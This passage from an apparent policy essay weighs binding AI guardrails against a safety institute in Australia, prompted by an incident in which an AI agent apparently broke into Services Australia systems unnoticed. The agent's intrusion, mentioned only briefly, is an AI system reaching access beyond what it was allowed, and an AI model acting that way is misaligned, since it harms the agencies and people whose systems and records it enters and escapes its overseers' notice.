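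Supporters of binding rules can answer that existing law mostly acts after someone has noticed the harm. Services Australia did not know about the agent, whereas a person refused a loan at least knows about the refusal. OpenAI and Anthropic conceded in parliament that they report such breaches at their own discretion. The next incident could involve patients' records or a power station, and if the government waits for incidents to expose each gap in the law, the first one may be very damaging.

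The second argument is more convincing when applied to frontier developers, because they hold information that nobody else can get. An institute cannot replace a duty to report incidents or a right to examine a model, but it can do much of what Australia first wanted from it in areas where a regulator can already demand records and punish offenders. The break-in is therefore a good reason for the planned reporting and access duties, but a weak one for reviving all ten guardrails for every high-risk use of AI.
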